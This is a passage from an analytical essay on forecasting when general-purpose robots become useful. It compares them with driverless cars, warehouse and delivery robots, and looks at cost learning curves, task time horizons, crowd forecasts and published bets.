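The case for more data would be much stronger if a company published a scaling curve for success rate on real robots, then collected the data and reached the predicted rate. A curve for prediction error wouldn't be enough. The company would also have to keep its sensors and training method fixed, so that the improvement couldn't be credited to something else, as it can be with GEN-1.

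A robot without touch sensors that could reliably take a key out of a pocket would be strong evidence against Brooks's argument, because the cloth would hide the key from its cameras. Researchers would still have to check whether the robot was using a crude form of touch, since it might sense contact through the current in its motors.

The opposite result would be a failure rate that levels off before the robot is reliable enough to be useful. If it stayed at 5% through two tenfold increases in varied data, collecting more would be a poor investment. Before concluding that dexterity needs a new idea, researchers would have to try a larger model, because Generalist's smallest models stopped improving while its larger ones continued to improve.

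Researchers could also test touch directly by repeating the peg experiment on real robots, with touch sensors in place of the wrist camera. They would train one group of robots with touch and another without it on the same demonstrations, then add more demonstrations until it was clear how each group's performance improved with data. If both groups approached the same limit, the main benefit of touch would be that robots needed fewer demonstrations. If only the robots with touch could become reliable enough to be useful, companies relying on ordinary video would have to change what they collect.

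Slow, repetitive work that cameras and simple grippers can handle looks like an engineering problem for now, and GEN-1 strengthens that view. Work guided mainly by touch is still an open problem. It would become an engineering problem if a robot did one such task reliably and the same method then worked on others.

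## How far does the history of driverless cars apply to other robots?

When Sergey Levine said that general-purpose robots might be only a few years away, Patel asked him why they wouldn't repeat the history of self-driving cars. Google began its project in 2009, and Patel remembered that as a teenager he had watched demonstrations in which a car drove to a Taco Bell and back. He suggested that robots might likewise produce a good demonstration in five years and then need another ten to become reliable.

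The failures of driverless cars are well documented, which makes them an attractive comparison for other robots. How well the comparison applies depends on which features of driving caused the delay and whether the robot's job shares them.

| Feature | Driverless taxi | General-purpose robot | Which has it easier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine | Ordinary cars already worked well with a human driver | Bodies are improving fast, but no robot hand matches a human hand overall | Taxi |
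| Number of tasks | One | Potentially thousands | Taxi, unless the robot starts with one task |
| Contact with objects | The car should touch nothing but the road | Most of the work consists of touching and moving things | Taxi |
| Human training data | Anyone who drives a car fitted with sensors records the controls the computer needs | Ordinary handwork leaves no such record | Taxi |
| Cost of an error | Possibly a death | Anything from a crumpled shirt to a broken hip | Robot, in many jobs |
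| Safe stop | Usually available | Depends on the body and the task | Taxi |
| Starting small | One mapped suburb, with all the traffic in it | One task on one table, with a person nearby | Robot |
| Regulation | Permission to use public roads, and safety recalls | Workplace rules indoors, local rules on sidewalks | Robot, on private property |

Any one of these rows can decide the matter, so it isn't enough to count how many favor each side. A robot without suitable hands can't do a job even if its mistakes do little harm. Teleoperation can test the first row. A person can drive an ordinary car safely, which shows that the car is good enough and lacks only an automated driver. Likewise, if a skilled operator can fold laundry through a robot's grippers, the robot's hardware is good enough for that task and only the software is missing. If the operator can't button a shirt through them, better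 software alone probably won't be enough, unless the fault lies in the remote controls.

### Why other robots could go faster

Levine thinks Google started at a bad time. In 2009, engineers could tune a perception system until it gave a very good demonstration, but they would "hit a brick wall" when they tried to make it work more generally. By 2025, learned models worked much better in unfamiliar surroundings. Levine said this makes 2025 a better year to start than 2009 but doesn't make robotics easier than driving.

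Waymo's history supports him. Its error rate in detecting pedestrians fell a hundredfold within months after its engineers began using deep learning, and a robot company that starts now has such methods from the beginning. But long after that advance, Waymo still took more than five years to expand from one city to ten. Patel also pointed out that Google, Meta and others had been training robots with transformers for years and kept having problems.

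Robots can also start with simpler, safer tasks. Levine said that nobody would let a five-year-old drive a car, but many people would let a child wash the dishes unsupervised, even though dishes break. He expects a robot to start with something like making the coffee and eventually run the whole coffee shop. A driverless car cannot start with such an easy task, because even in one quiet suburb it must deal with whatever comes down the street. It also has to keep up with traffic from the first day, whereas a slow robot can still be useful.

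Other robots can also recover from mistakes more easily than cars can. A robot that folds a shirt badly can usually see the fault and try again, whereas a car that hits a cyclist can't undo the collision. When the robot succeeds, it also has a record of how to correct that error. For errors a robot shouldn't make even once, Levine relies on the common sense of general AI models, which can make a reasonable guess about what happens to someone who walks past a slippery-floor sign.

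This works only if the robot notices the mistake. A robot that puts a woollen jumper in a hot wash gets no warning until the jumper comes out shrunk, and one that leaves the freezer ajar may get none.

### Why they could go slower

Levine says manipulation is in some ways much harder than driving. A driving computer mainly controls the car's direction and speed, while a computer controlling a robot hand may have to coordinate more than twenty independent movements and apply the right forces. Carmakers had also spent about a century improving steering, brakes and tyres before Google added its computer, but robot makers are still trying to build jointed fingers that can survive industrial use.

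Steve Newman, who writes Second Thoughts, points out that a self-driving car that can't handle a situation can pull over or, in the worst case, brake. A general-purpose robot that freezes might topple in mid-step, drop what it is carrying, trip the person it was helping or leave something on the stove. Newman adds that robots are harder to supervise than software agents. A developer can have each email reviewed before an agent sends it, but a robot moves constantly, so it's hard to single out the few movements that need checking.

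Whether a robot can stop safely depends on the robot and the job. An arm bolted to a table can stop safely while folding towels, and so can a wheeled robot carrying a box. A walking robot needs power to stay upright, and no robot can safely stop halfway through frying an egg. Stopped cars can also cause problems, as when stationary Waymos blocked streets during the San Francisco power cut, but people usually have time to sort those problems out, which they don't with a pan of hot oil.

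### Which jobs resemble driving?

Christiano warned against expecting the trouble with driverless cars to recur everywhere, because driving depends unusually heavily on vigilance, even for people. "Most jobs aren't like that!" he wrote. He had software engineers in mind, but physical jobs also differ in how much vigilance they require.

Suppose a robot saves an amount *s* each time it attempts a task, and each failure costs *c*. Roughly, using the robot saves money overall only if its failure rate is below *s / c*. The amounts in this table are invented for illustration.

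| Job | Saving per attempt | Cost of a failure | Highest failure rate that pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a shirt | $0.50 | $1, because someone has to refold it | 50% |
| Picking an item in a warehouse | $0.20 | $1, for a worker's time and another trip by the shelf | 20% |
| Helping someone out of bed | $10 | $50,000, for a fall and a broken hip | 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000 |

Folding laundry is the least like driving, since a bad fold hurts nobody and anyone can see it. Warehouse picking falls between the two. Most failed picks only waste time, but if the robot crushes an item or takes the wrong one, the mistake may go unnoticed until the customer opens the box.

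Elder care is the robot job most like driving. Newman notes that a robot would have to judge whether a hitch in a resident's stride is normal or a sign that the person is about to stumble. The robot would have to react immediately, while touching the person, and often without a safe way to stop. A failure rate of 1 in 5,000 wouldn't be acceptable just because the robot was profitable. In a nursing home where 50 residents each need help out of bed three times a day, that rate would mean about 11 falls a year.

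Elder care also lacks the early demonstrations that driving had. Google's cars passed demanding road tests within about 18 months. In August 2026, Brooks wrote that nobody had given a solid, repeatable demonstration of even one task such as getting a person into bed, washing them or helping them use the toilet.

A job can become more like driving when its surroundings change. A robot that folds laundry in a closed room can make many mistakes without hurting anyone, but very few are acceptable if it then carries the basket downstairs past a toddler.

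### Robots that are already at work

Vacuum cleaners, warehouse robots and sidewalk delivery robots fall between driverless cars and general-purpose robots. All three are in regular use, so these arguments can be checked against them.

| Robots | Start | Scale | Human help that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum cleaners from iRobot, which Brooks co-founded | On sale since 2002 | 55 million cleaning robots by 2026 | Owners empty them and free them when they get stuck |
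| Amazon's mobile robots | Purchase of Kiva Systems in 2012 | Most of a fleet of over a million | People pick goods from the shelves the robots bring |
| Amazon's robot arms | First tests in 2021 | Thousands by October 2026 | People pick what the arms can't |
| Starship's sidewalk robots | Prototype in 2014, commercial service in 2018 | More than 3,000 by 2026 | Shops load them, customers unload them, and remote staff assist |
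| Waymo's taxis, for comparison | Google's project in 2009, public service in 2020 | About 3,900 by mid-2026 | Remote staff and depot workers |

Robot vacuum cleaners spread widely because their makers avoided nearly everything that makes housework hard. The robot stays on the floor, weighs little and doesn't have to grasp anything. It can stop anywhere, and if it misses a patch today it will probably cover it tomorrow, so the long tail of unusual situations hardly matters.

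After more than twenty years, robot vacuum cleaners still mostly just clean floors. This is some evidence against Levine's expectation that robots that start with a small job will take on larger ones. He could fairly answer that the early vacuum cleaners had no arms and couldn't learn from one another's experience.

### Carrying and picking in warehouses

Amazon had more than a million robots 13 years after it bought Kiva, according to TechRadar's *Amazon cans a major warehouse robotics project*. Kiva's robots slide under a shelf, lift it and carry it to a worker, so Amazon could automate the walking without first automating the picking. Amazon also controls its warehouses, so it can lay out the floor to suit the robots and doesn't need permission to run them on public roads.

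Picking has spread much more slowly. Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026) reports that only a few thousand of Amazon's robots are arms that can grasp goods or packages. Amazon still has more than 1.5 million employees, according to Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026). Robin, the first arm Amazon developed entirely itself, lifts packages with suction cups. When Amazon trained a model on records of real picks to choose where Robin should grip, 93.73% of picks succeeded, compared with 92.28% for the conventional method. That is about a fifth fewer failures, which is useful but far from the tenfold reduction needed to add a nine of reliability.

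Amazon's Vulcan has a harder job. It senses force and takes single items out of crowded compartments, some so high that workers need a ladder. Between January and March 2025, it succeeded in 4,690 of 5,157 attempts, or 90.9%, Huxiu reports. About 19.4% of requests went to people because the software couldn't plan how to get the item out. If Vulcan attempted all the rest, it completed about 73% of all requests.

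No driverless taxi could open to the public with figures like these. Vulcan can work in a real warehouse because a person can finish almost any job it fails to do, as Levine's argument suggests. After a mistake, the shelf still has to make another trip to a human worker, which adds to the traffic on the floor. Amazon does not plan to use Vulcan more widely until 2027.

Developing a prototype faster doesn't guarantee a product, either. In October 2025, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented Blue Jay, a system that coordinated several arms at one workstation. Amazon had developed it in about a year using simulation, while Robin and another arm, Sparrow, had each taken more than three, according to BGR's *Amazon Quietly Abandoned Its Robot Innovation*. Blue Jay could handle about 75% of the item types Amazon stores. By late February 2026, Amazon had stopped using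 it. BGR reports that it was expensive, hard to manufacture and a poor fit with how the warehouse worked. These are Barak's "smaller" problems, and developing the prototype faster hadn't removed them.

Brooks says his company has no remote operators for its mobile warehouse robots, and that anyone in the building can take hold of a robot and redirect it. Relying on workers who are already there costs much less than a control room.

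### Driving on the sidewalk

Sidewalk delivery robots are the robots most similar to driverless cars, but they are much less dangerous. Lisa Johnson of Starship Technologies told British MPs that its robots average 3 miles an hour and that a collision would transfer about 58 joules, roughly the same as being bumped into by someone in the street (House of Commons Transport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023)). A car carries more than a thousand times as much kinetic energy as a delivery robot, according to Serve Robotics' *Form 10-K* for 2024. A delivery robot also waits when it can't determine whether a crossing is safe.

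The lower risk seems to have helped these robots start sooner. By its own account, Starship Technologies went from a prototype to a commercial service in four years, while Google and Waymo needed eleven. But Starship then took eight years to reach about 3,000 robots, while Waymo had more taxis than that less than six years after opening its service. Starship's running totals imply about 1.8 million deliveries in 2022, 1.3 million in 2024 and 2.5 million in 2025. Its service areas more than doubled between 2022 and 2024, so the drop in deliveries probably had more to do with demand, or with how fully it used each robot, than with the technology.

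A large fleet can also earn very little. Serve, an American competitor, went from about 100 robots to more than 2,000 during 2025, yet its revenue that year was $2.7 million, according to S&P Global (2026). If the fleet grew steadily, it earned about $2,600 per robot. Analysts expected revenue to rise almost tenfold in 2026. A taxi company can afford a much more expensive machine because people pay more for a ride than for food delivery.

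People still help with every robot delivery. Brooks counts at least three people, including one who puts the food in, the customer who takes it out, and a remote operator who can take over. In Pulse 2.0's *Starship*, a Starship executive says that 99% of road crossings happen without human intervention. Starship Technologies' *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026) reports about 200 million crossings for 10 million deliveries, or 20 per delivery. If interventions are independent, about 18% of deliveries need help with at least one crossing (1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18).

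Serve's remote supervisors also watch its robots by video and help at crossings, according to Serve Robotics' *Form 10-K* for 2025. A year earlier, the company explained that a robot that needs no human help takes substantially more time and money to build than one that gets occasional help. Coco, another competitor, began with remote human drivers and used data from their trips to train its software. *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets* (Jones, 2026) reports that the company announced a self-driving model in February 2026. This is the gradual handover Levine expects, though the new robot will need a longer record before anyone can judge how much help it needs.

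Starting in easy places also seems to have worked. Starship ran its delivery robots on American university campuses for years, and its chief executive, Ahti Heinla, calls that the right foundation. In June 2026 the company decided to leave campuses and concentrate on delivering food and groceries in cities (Starship Technologies (2026)). It says its robots now make about one in five grocery deliveries in Finland, and that each delivery costs $3–4 less than one by courier.

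Cities regulate delivery robots even though they move slowly. Toronto has kept them off its sidewalks since 2021, San Francisco restricts them to less busy areas, and two small parts of Chicago have banned them, according to MyJoyOnline's *'We had to get out of the way'*. Pedestrians complain about having to step aside. Like driverless cars, the robots also still face many rare situations that they handle badly. Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* mentions robots that smashed into glass bus shelters, got stuck in snow or met head-on and blocked each other.

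None of this automates the last few yards of a delivery, where a courier climbs the steps and puts the package inside the front door. Brooks says he has seen no plausible demonstration of a robot doing that. Sidewalk delivery companies have automated the driving but leave the loading and unloading to the shop and the customer.

### What a single history can't tell a forecaster

A reference class is a group of past cases similar enough that their average can serve as a first estimate. Driverless cars are only one case, so a forecaster can get a first estimate from them but can't tell how much outcomes vary.

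Even the average depends on where the history begins. Carnegie Mellon's self-driving truck appeared 34 years before Waymo's first public service, Google's project began 11 years before it, and Karpathy's perfect ride through Palo Alto was about 6 years before it. If general-purpose robots in 2026 are at the stage cars had reached at one of those three points, and take as long as cars did from there, their first real service would come in 2060, 2037 or 2032. We can't tell from the history of cars which starting point is right.

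Other robots provide more evidence about development times. Starship took four years from prototype to service, and Robin and Sparrow each took more than three from idea to operation. But these are successful machines built for narrow tasks, and a list of successes makes development look faster and less risky than it is. In the autumn of 2025, such a list would have included Blue Jay as a one-year success. Forecasters can learn more by asking which parts of the history of driverless cars apply to a particular job.

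| Lesson from driving | Where it applies | Where it applies less |
|---|---|---|
| Rare failures can delay a service for years after a good demonstration | Elder care, cooking, walking among people | Folding laundry, sorting packages |
| Expansion takes years even after the first service works | Warehouse picking, sidewalk delivery, most home robots | Products that customers can set up themselves |
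| People go on helping after a company calls its machine autonomous | Delivery, picking, unfamiliar household chores | Jobs where an occasional miss doesn't matter |
| Local governments can slow the machine down or ban it | Sidewalks and other public places | Private warehouses |
| An advance made for another purpose can remove an obstacle | Seeing, planning, understanding instructions | Hands and touch, so far |

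A forecaster who applies Waymo's whole timetable to laundry-folding robots will probably expect them too late, because people can use these robots while they still make mistakes that would be intolerable on a road. The same timetable could lead the forecaster to expect elder-care robots too early. Those robots need to be at least as reliable as a driverless car, and their makers have yet to give the kind of convincing demonstration that Google's cars gave within two years.

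## What can trends, surveys and bets show about robots?

After deciding which obstacles are engineering problems, forecasters still have to estimate dates. They can extrapolate falling costs or growing abilities, collect other people's estimates, or bet against someone who disagrees. Each method has a track record, though mostly from outside robotics.

### Learning curves

In 1936 a study of aeroplane production found that the cost of each plane fell by a constant fraction whenever the total number built doubled. Wright's law, named after the study's author, gives the cost of a unit as *C(x) = C₁x^(−b)*, where *x* is the number of units produced so far, *C₁* is the cost of the first unit and *b* measures how fast costs fall. Each doubling of *x* multiplies the cost by 2^(−b).

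The exponent varies a lot between products. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimated it for 51 technologies, including these six.

| Technology | Exponent *b* | Fall in cost per doubling of output | Fall in cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.85 | 44% | 39% |
| Memory chips | 0.68 | 38% | 36% |
| Solar modules | 0.38 | 23% | 11% |
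| Black-and-white televisions | 0.37 | 23% | 6% |
| Primary aluminium | 0.21 | 13% | 2% |
| Wind turbines | 0.07 | 5% | 4% |

Unitree's falling prices are weak evidence for adding humanoid robots to this list. The average price of its humanoids fell by 72% in two years, but the company's costs fell much less. The price would have fallen by about 27% per doubling of total output if output had doubled four times in that period (1 − 0.28^(1/4) ≈ 0.27), slightly faster than for solar modules. Unitree's sales figures show more than ten doublings, from 5 robots to 5,632, which makes the drop per doubling much smaller.

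| Unitree series | Doublings of total sales | Fall per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid price, with four doublings assumed | 4 | 27% |
| Humanoid price, 2023–2025 | 10.1 | 12% |
| Humanoid cost, 2023–2025 | 10.1 | 2% |
| Humanoid cost, 2024–2025 | 3.8 | 7% |
| Robot dog cost, 2023–2025 | 3.4 | 13% |

The first five humanoids distort the longer series, because going from 5 robots to 40 counts as three doublings, but manufacturers learn very little from building so few. The figure for robot dogs is probably too low, because it leaves out the dogs Unitree sold before 2023. Lafond and colleagues fill such gaps by assuming that earlier production grew at the same rate as recorded production. With their correction, the estimated fall in the cost of a robot dog is about 17% per doubling.

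A change in what a company sells can also look like technical progress. Suppose a company sells only large robots at 200,000 yuan, then introduces a small one at 80,000 yuan that comes to make up 90% of the robots it sells. The average price falls by 54%, to 92,000 yuan, although neither robot has become cheaper. Unitree sold more of its smaller model in 2025, so even its cost figures partly reflect the shift to smaller robots.

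A forecast depends heavily on which of these rates it uses. Unitree would have to make about 35,000 robots in total to halve its cost per humanoid if costs fell as fast as they did for solar modules. It would have to make about 177,000 at the 13% rate for robot dogs, and about 4 million at 7%. To predict a date with Wright's law, a forecaster also has to predict how fast output will grow.

### How far off are cost forecasts?

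In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested a simpler rule, that costs keep falling by the same percentage each year. For each of 53 technologies, they chose past dates, fitted the trend to the six years of data before each date, and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with what happened.

One model treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk that drifts downward, so each year's surprise permanently shifts the path. The expected squared error of a forecast is then *K²(τ + τ²/m)*, where *K* is the typical size of a yearly surprise, *τ* is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from future surprises and the second from misjudging the trend. With six years of data (*m* = 5), the typical error of a ten-year forecast is five times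 that of a one-year forecast.

The formula described well how the errors grew, although the actual squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because good and bad years tend to cluster. Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. At longer horizons, progress was slightly slower than the trend predicted.

Three years of Unitree data give only two yearly changes. Even if robot costs are no more volatile than the price of solar modules (*K* ≈ 0.15), the formula's 95% range for a five-year forecast runs from less than a third of the predicted cost to more than three times as much. With 33 yearly changes, as there are for solar modules, the range would be about half to double. A few more years of sales will make robot costs much easier to forecast, provided the products stay comparable.

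Wright's law did only slightly better than the yearly trend, even though Lafond and colleagues gave it the true future output. For most products, output grows at a fairly steady percentage each year, so a cost trend tied to output is hard to tell apart from one tied to time. The two rules would disagree if a government or a rich company suddenly bought a million robots, because Wright's law would predict a sharp fall in cost. That prediction would be right only if higher production causes lower costs, and the causation may partly run the other way, since lower prices also lead people to buy more.

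This is a good record for products that already work, so learning curves are useful for estimating the future cost of motors, batteries and complete robots. But it probably makes technology look more predictable than it is, because Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly become cheaper, including nuclear power, whose cost had risen. Someone forecasting the price of an industrial five-fingered hand can't yet know whether it will belong with the technologies they kept or the ones they dropped.

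### How long a task can a machine do?

Costs don't measure what a robot can do. For AI software, the best-known measure of ability comes from METR, an organization that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and calculates how long a task, in human time, the model can complete with a 50% success rate. It calls this length the model's 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In an update, METR (2026) found the same doubling time over the whole period, but a doubling time of only 89 days for models released since 2024.

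METR also compared different kinds of work in 2025. An early version covered software, science questions, mathematics contests, video understanding, computer use and Tesla's driver-assistance system, but not robots. Performance in mathematics had improved about fiftyfold in a year, while Tesla's system had improved only sixfold in three years, or one doubling every 14 months. The comparison used Tesla data because the Waymo data went back less than a year and didn't include a clearly defined count of the times a person had to take over. The driving trend may therefore reflect Tesla's system more than driving technology in general.

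In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR reports similar exponential trends in other kinds of work but very different horizons, and it expects the horizons for all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The time a task takes people is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. Epoch AI notes, for example, that the best systems at the time completed only a little over 40% of simple computer tasks that take people about two minutes, although they could find information in texts that would take a person days to read.

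A robot's horizon is probably a few minutes, since the most impressive demonstrations involve tasks that take a person several minutes at most. If it is four minutes, a task that takes a person eight hours is 120 times as long, or nearly seven doublings away. Those doublings would take about eight years at the rate of Tesla's system, four years at the long-run rate for software and less than two at the recent rate. None of these rates was measured on general-purpose robots, so the calculation mainly shows how much the forecast depends on the choice of trend.

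It also ends with a robot that fails half the time. If failures occur at a constant rate, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is *e^(−t/T)*, where *T* is the average time between failures. We can use this to calculate how much longer it would take to reach the same task length at a higher success rate.

| Required success rate | How many times shorter the horizon is than at 50% | Extra time if it doubles every 7 months | Extra time if it doubles every 14 months |
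|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | 1 year | 2 years |
| 99% | 69 | 3.6 years | 7 years |
| 99.9% | 693 | 5.5 years | 11 years |

The real delay may be longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that time horizons at 80% success were roughly five times shorter than at 50%, rather than three. But a robot that catches its own mistakes can gain reliability faster than its success rate on single attempts would suggest.

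If Tesla's sixfold improvement in three years was in the time between failures, a tenfold improvement, or one more nine, would take almost four years at that rate. Karpathy's rough count of two or three nines in five years implies faster progress, but it covers an earlier period, so both figures may be about right.

### A ladder of delegable work

In *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (November 2026), the robotics group Grid Robotics proposed a different measure, a "ladder of delegable work" that ranks robots by how much responsibility someone can hand over to them.

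| Level | Example | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Primitive | Pick up a cup and check that the grasp worked | Established |
| 2. Task | Make and serve a coffee | Folding laundry in unfamiliar homes; a four-minute job of unloading and reloading a dishwasher |
| 3. Workflow | Prepare breakfast for four, with everything ready together | An hour of laundry-room work at one company; more than three hours of chained tasks in simulation |
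| 4. Role | Take charge of a household's breakfasts from day to day | None in an ordinary setting without human repair |

The ladder avoids one weakness of time horizons. A robot that folds napkins for 24 hours stays at level 2 because it repeats one short task, while a robot that cooks eggs and toast so that both are hot reaches level 3 in ten minutes. Anyone who claims a level should also state the duration and complexity of the work and the space it covered, from a single workstation to a site with several buildings. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* also calls for every result to include the human help the robot needed and the cost of each completed task, details that companies often leave out.

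Nobody can fit a trend to the ladder's four levels, because the distance from a task to a workflow has no unit. The ladder also requires a robot to be reliable but doesn't specify a success rate. Sunday Robotics reports that its robot folded laundry 99.1% of the time in homes it hadn't seen before. DYNA Robotics reports that its robot's work met customers' standards 87% of the time at sites outside its training data. Both results count as evidence for level 2, although a customer would see about 14 times as many failures from DYNA's robot as from Sunday's.

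Sunday's result is interesting because Figure's robot managed only 56% on three familiar chores in new homes. But Sunday reported the result without an outside check, and it covers only one chore. If independent testers confirmed it, laundry in unfamiliar homes would start to look like an engineering problem, even if tidying and bed-making didn't.

A forecaster could use the ladder together with NASA's readiness levels. The ladder measures how much of a job the robot takes over, and the readiness level measures how thoroughly engineers have tested the robot. A robot that folds towels for paying customers might be at level 2 on the ladder and level 9 in readiness, while one that makes breakfast in a laboratory would be at level 3 on the ladder and perhaps level 4 in readiness.

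### Asking a crowd

Forecasters who have no series of past results to extrapolate can ask specialists in the field. This is useful for open problems, because specialists may have noticed barriers that don't appear in any data. After losing his bet on driverless taxis, Paul Christiano concluded that the experts' doubts had contained information of this kind.

Experts can also be wrong together for a long time. Farmer and Lafond point out that forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. People who work on a technology read the same papers, and some of them need it to succeed. Farmer and Lafond recommend using expert opinion alongside trends.

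Forecasting websites combine the estimates of many people, not all of them specialists. In 2019, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts about AI from one such site, Metaculus, which offered prize money for accuracy. Forecasters predicted quantities such as the best score on a benchmark or the number of new papers in some field. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored the forecasts on the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

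The crowd expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and the number of papers. These errors cancelled out, so its forecasts showed no overall bias. About 70% of them beat a guess that treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely, which would score zero. The crowd's average score was 0.70, well below the site's average of 2.17 for questions with numerical answers. Forecasts were no better on questions with more forecasters or shorter horizons.

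Prieto says these results are consistent with AI advancing surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its effects on the world lag behind. He has doubts about this reading, partly because some of the other measures had little to do with AI, such as the power of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

Holson expected companies to take much longer with his first set of household tasks than they did, while more than 150 experts expected driverless cars in any city by 2026. Two cases can't establish a rule, but a crowd could easily be too pessimistic about when a robot will pass a defined test and too optimistic about when people will be using it at work. It therefore seems wise to ask about the two dates separately.

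The question should also specify a stage, such as a demonstration or wide adoption. Otherwise, respondents will forecast different events, and the median will combine their answers as if they had all forecast the same one.

### The dishwashing bet

In 2022, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet up to $1,000 against people who thought extremely powerful AI might be only a few years away. They listed seven milestones they considered unlikely to be reached quickly and set a deadline of 1 January 2026. Five concerned software or computing, one a household robot and one Tesla.

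Barnett conceded in March 2023, almost three years early. Looking back, he called nearly all the predictions poor, with one exception.

| Milestone | Barnett's later view | State at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | The trend already pointed above 90% | Average scores above 90%; less clear for every single subject |
| A training run of 10³⁰ operations, or on $1 billion of hardware | Likely if the existing trend continued | Far short of 10³⁰ operations; spending harder to establish |
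| Over 90% on MATH, a set of contest problems | Most of the problems need little insight | Met |
| Over 80% on the hardest problems of APPS, a programming test | Wrong programs could pass the test | No clear result |
| Gold medal in the IMO Grand Challenge, a mathematics contest for AI | He may have overestimated the difficulty | Gold-medal scores on the 2025 problems, some with formally checked proofs; less clear whether any system met all the challenge's rules |
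| A robot that washes dishes and puts them away | Still seemed right | Not met |
| A Tesla that makes less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | He wasn't sure what he had been thinking | Not shown |

The robot had to wash the dishes, take them out of an ordinary dishwasher and stack them in a cabinet. It had to do this reliably, without breaking any, and in less than 120% of the time a person needs. The time limit alone would have ruled out nearly every household robot at the deadline, because typical robots were three to ten times slower than people. In 2026, Figure showed a robot that unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, but a single demonstration doesn't show that the robot is reliable.

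Barnett came to think the Tesla milestone was modest. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year covers 100,000 miles in a little over eight years, and many people drive much further without a serious accident. The milestone is also hard to score, because "major mistake" needs a definition and the employees in Tesla's taxis in 2025 could prevent a mistake before it became major.

Betting made Barnett and Besiroglu describe the robot precisely enough for anyone to score it, which forecasters rarely do. But it didn't make them examine the benchmarks first, and Barnett admitted that he hadn't noticed how easy some of them were. He was also surprised that so few people took the offer. A thousand dollars is little incentive to study seven separate fields, so the small number of takers is weak evidence of what people believed.

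The list also treated very different achievements as signs of the same thing. Software advanced quickly on several of the tests while household robots stayed well short of theirs, so a forecaster shouldn't use progress on written exams to set a date for a robot that does the dishes. A bet suits a narrow question with a deadline. We would need many such bets, on events that don't all depend on the same advance, to learn anything about a forecasting method.

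### When the method changes

The trends all measure progress with the methods used so far, so they can't show whether those methods will reach the goal. Unitree could halve the cost of a humanoid every year without making it any better at finding a key in a pocket. A success rate that rises steadily from 20% to 60% might continue to 99%, or it might level off at 70% because the cameras can't see what the fingers are doing. The data may look the same in both cases until the rate begins to level off.

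Defenders of trends rightly reply that many trends have continued even though the methods behind them changed. Engineers replace a method when it stops improving, and a measure such as cost per unit of power applies to whichever method they use. Farmer and Lafond found several clear, sudden changes in the trends in their cost data, but these were not large or common enough to make forecasting impossible. The length of software tasks that AI can complete also kept growing while developers improved several different things, including reasoning and the use of tools.

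Robotics may have just had such a change. Most companies had been training a separate model for each robot or group of tasks. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, researchers connected this general-purpose model to robots and let it choose actions and check the results. In an early evaluation in *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, it outperformed specially trained models on many robotics benchmarks without training on those tasks. Someone extrapolating only from the specially trained models would probably have expected those scores later.

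The new method has limits that benchmarks can hide. Systems built on such models take from several to forty seconds to make each decision, so another program has to control anything fast. Some tests pause the world while the model thinks. Teams also gave Astra different amounts of information and different numbers of actions, so their scores are hard to compare. The method is encouraging for planning and recovering from mistakes, but it helps less with touch, because better decisions about where to put the hand don't give the robot information about what its fingers are feeling.

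Past trends are therefore a better guide when the measure applies to any method and many teams have already made progress on it, as with the cost of a robot arm or the success rate at folding laundry. Nobody has yet given a repeatable demonstration of a robot helping a person into bed, so forecasters have no trend to extend for that task. They can only use a trend from another task, and must then explain why the two tasks should improve at the same rate.

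## Why do forecasters' dates for useful robots differ by decades?

When forecasters have no trend to extend, they have to judge for themselves how long the missing work will take. Their dates for capable robots range from 2026 to about fifty years from now.

| Forecaster | Event | Date or probability | Stake in the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, January 2026 | Humanoids match human-level ability | 2026 | Chief executive of Nvidia at the time |
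| Elon Musk, January 2026 | Tesla sells the public a safe, reliable humanoid that does almost anything it is asked | End of 2027 | Runs Tesla |
| Elon Musk, October 2026 | Tesla delivers humanoids to other companies for industrial work | Around the end of 2027 | Runs Tesla |
| Alex Gajewski, late 2026 | A robot assembles others of its own kind | Less than two years | Co-founded Pantograph, a robotics laboratory |
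| Sergey Levine, 2025 | A robot runs a household on its own | Median of 2030 | Co-founded Physical Intelligence |
| Jonathan Hurst, 2026 | Robots do useful work in homes | 10 years | Works at Agility Robotics, which makes industrial humanoids |
| Rodney Brooks | Robots' usable dexterity is still "pathetic" compared with human hands | Beyond 2036 | Co-founded a maker of wheeled robots |
| Ajeya Cotra | AI and its machines can keep multiplying without people | More likely than not within 10 years | None obvious |
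| Timothy B. Lee | The same event | Under 10% within 20 years; median 50 years; 10–20% never | None obvious |

### The events behind the dates

Some of these forecasts are compatible. Brooks, in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, compares robots with human hands, while Levine's household robot might manage with simple grippers, so both could be right in 2036. Gajewski's robot could assemble parts that people had made and delivered, so it would be very far from the self-sufficient AI that Cotra and Lee discuss.

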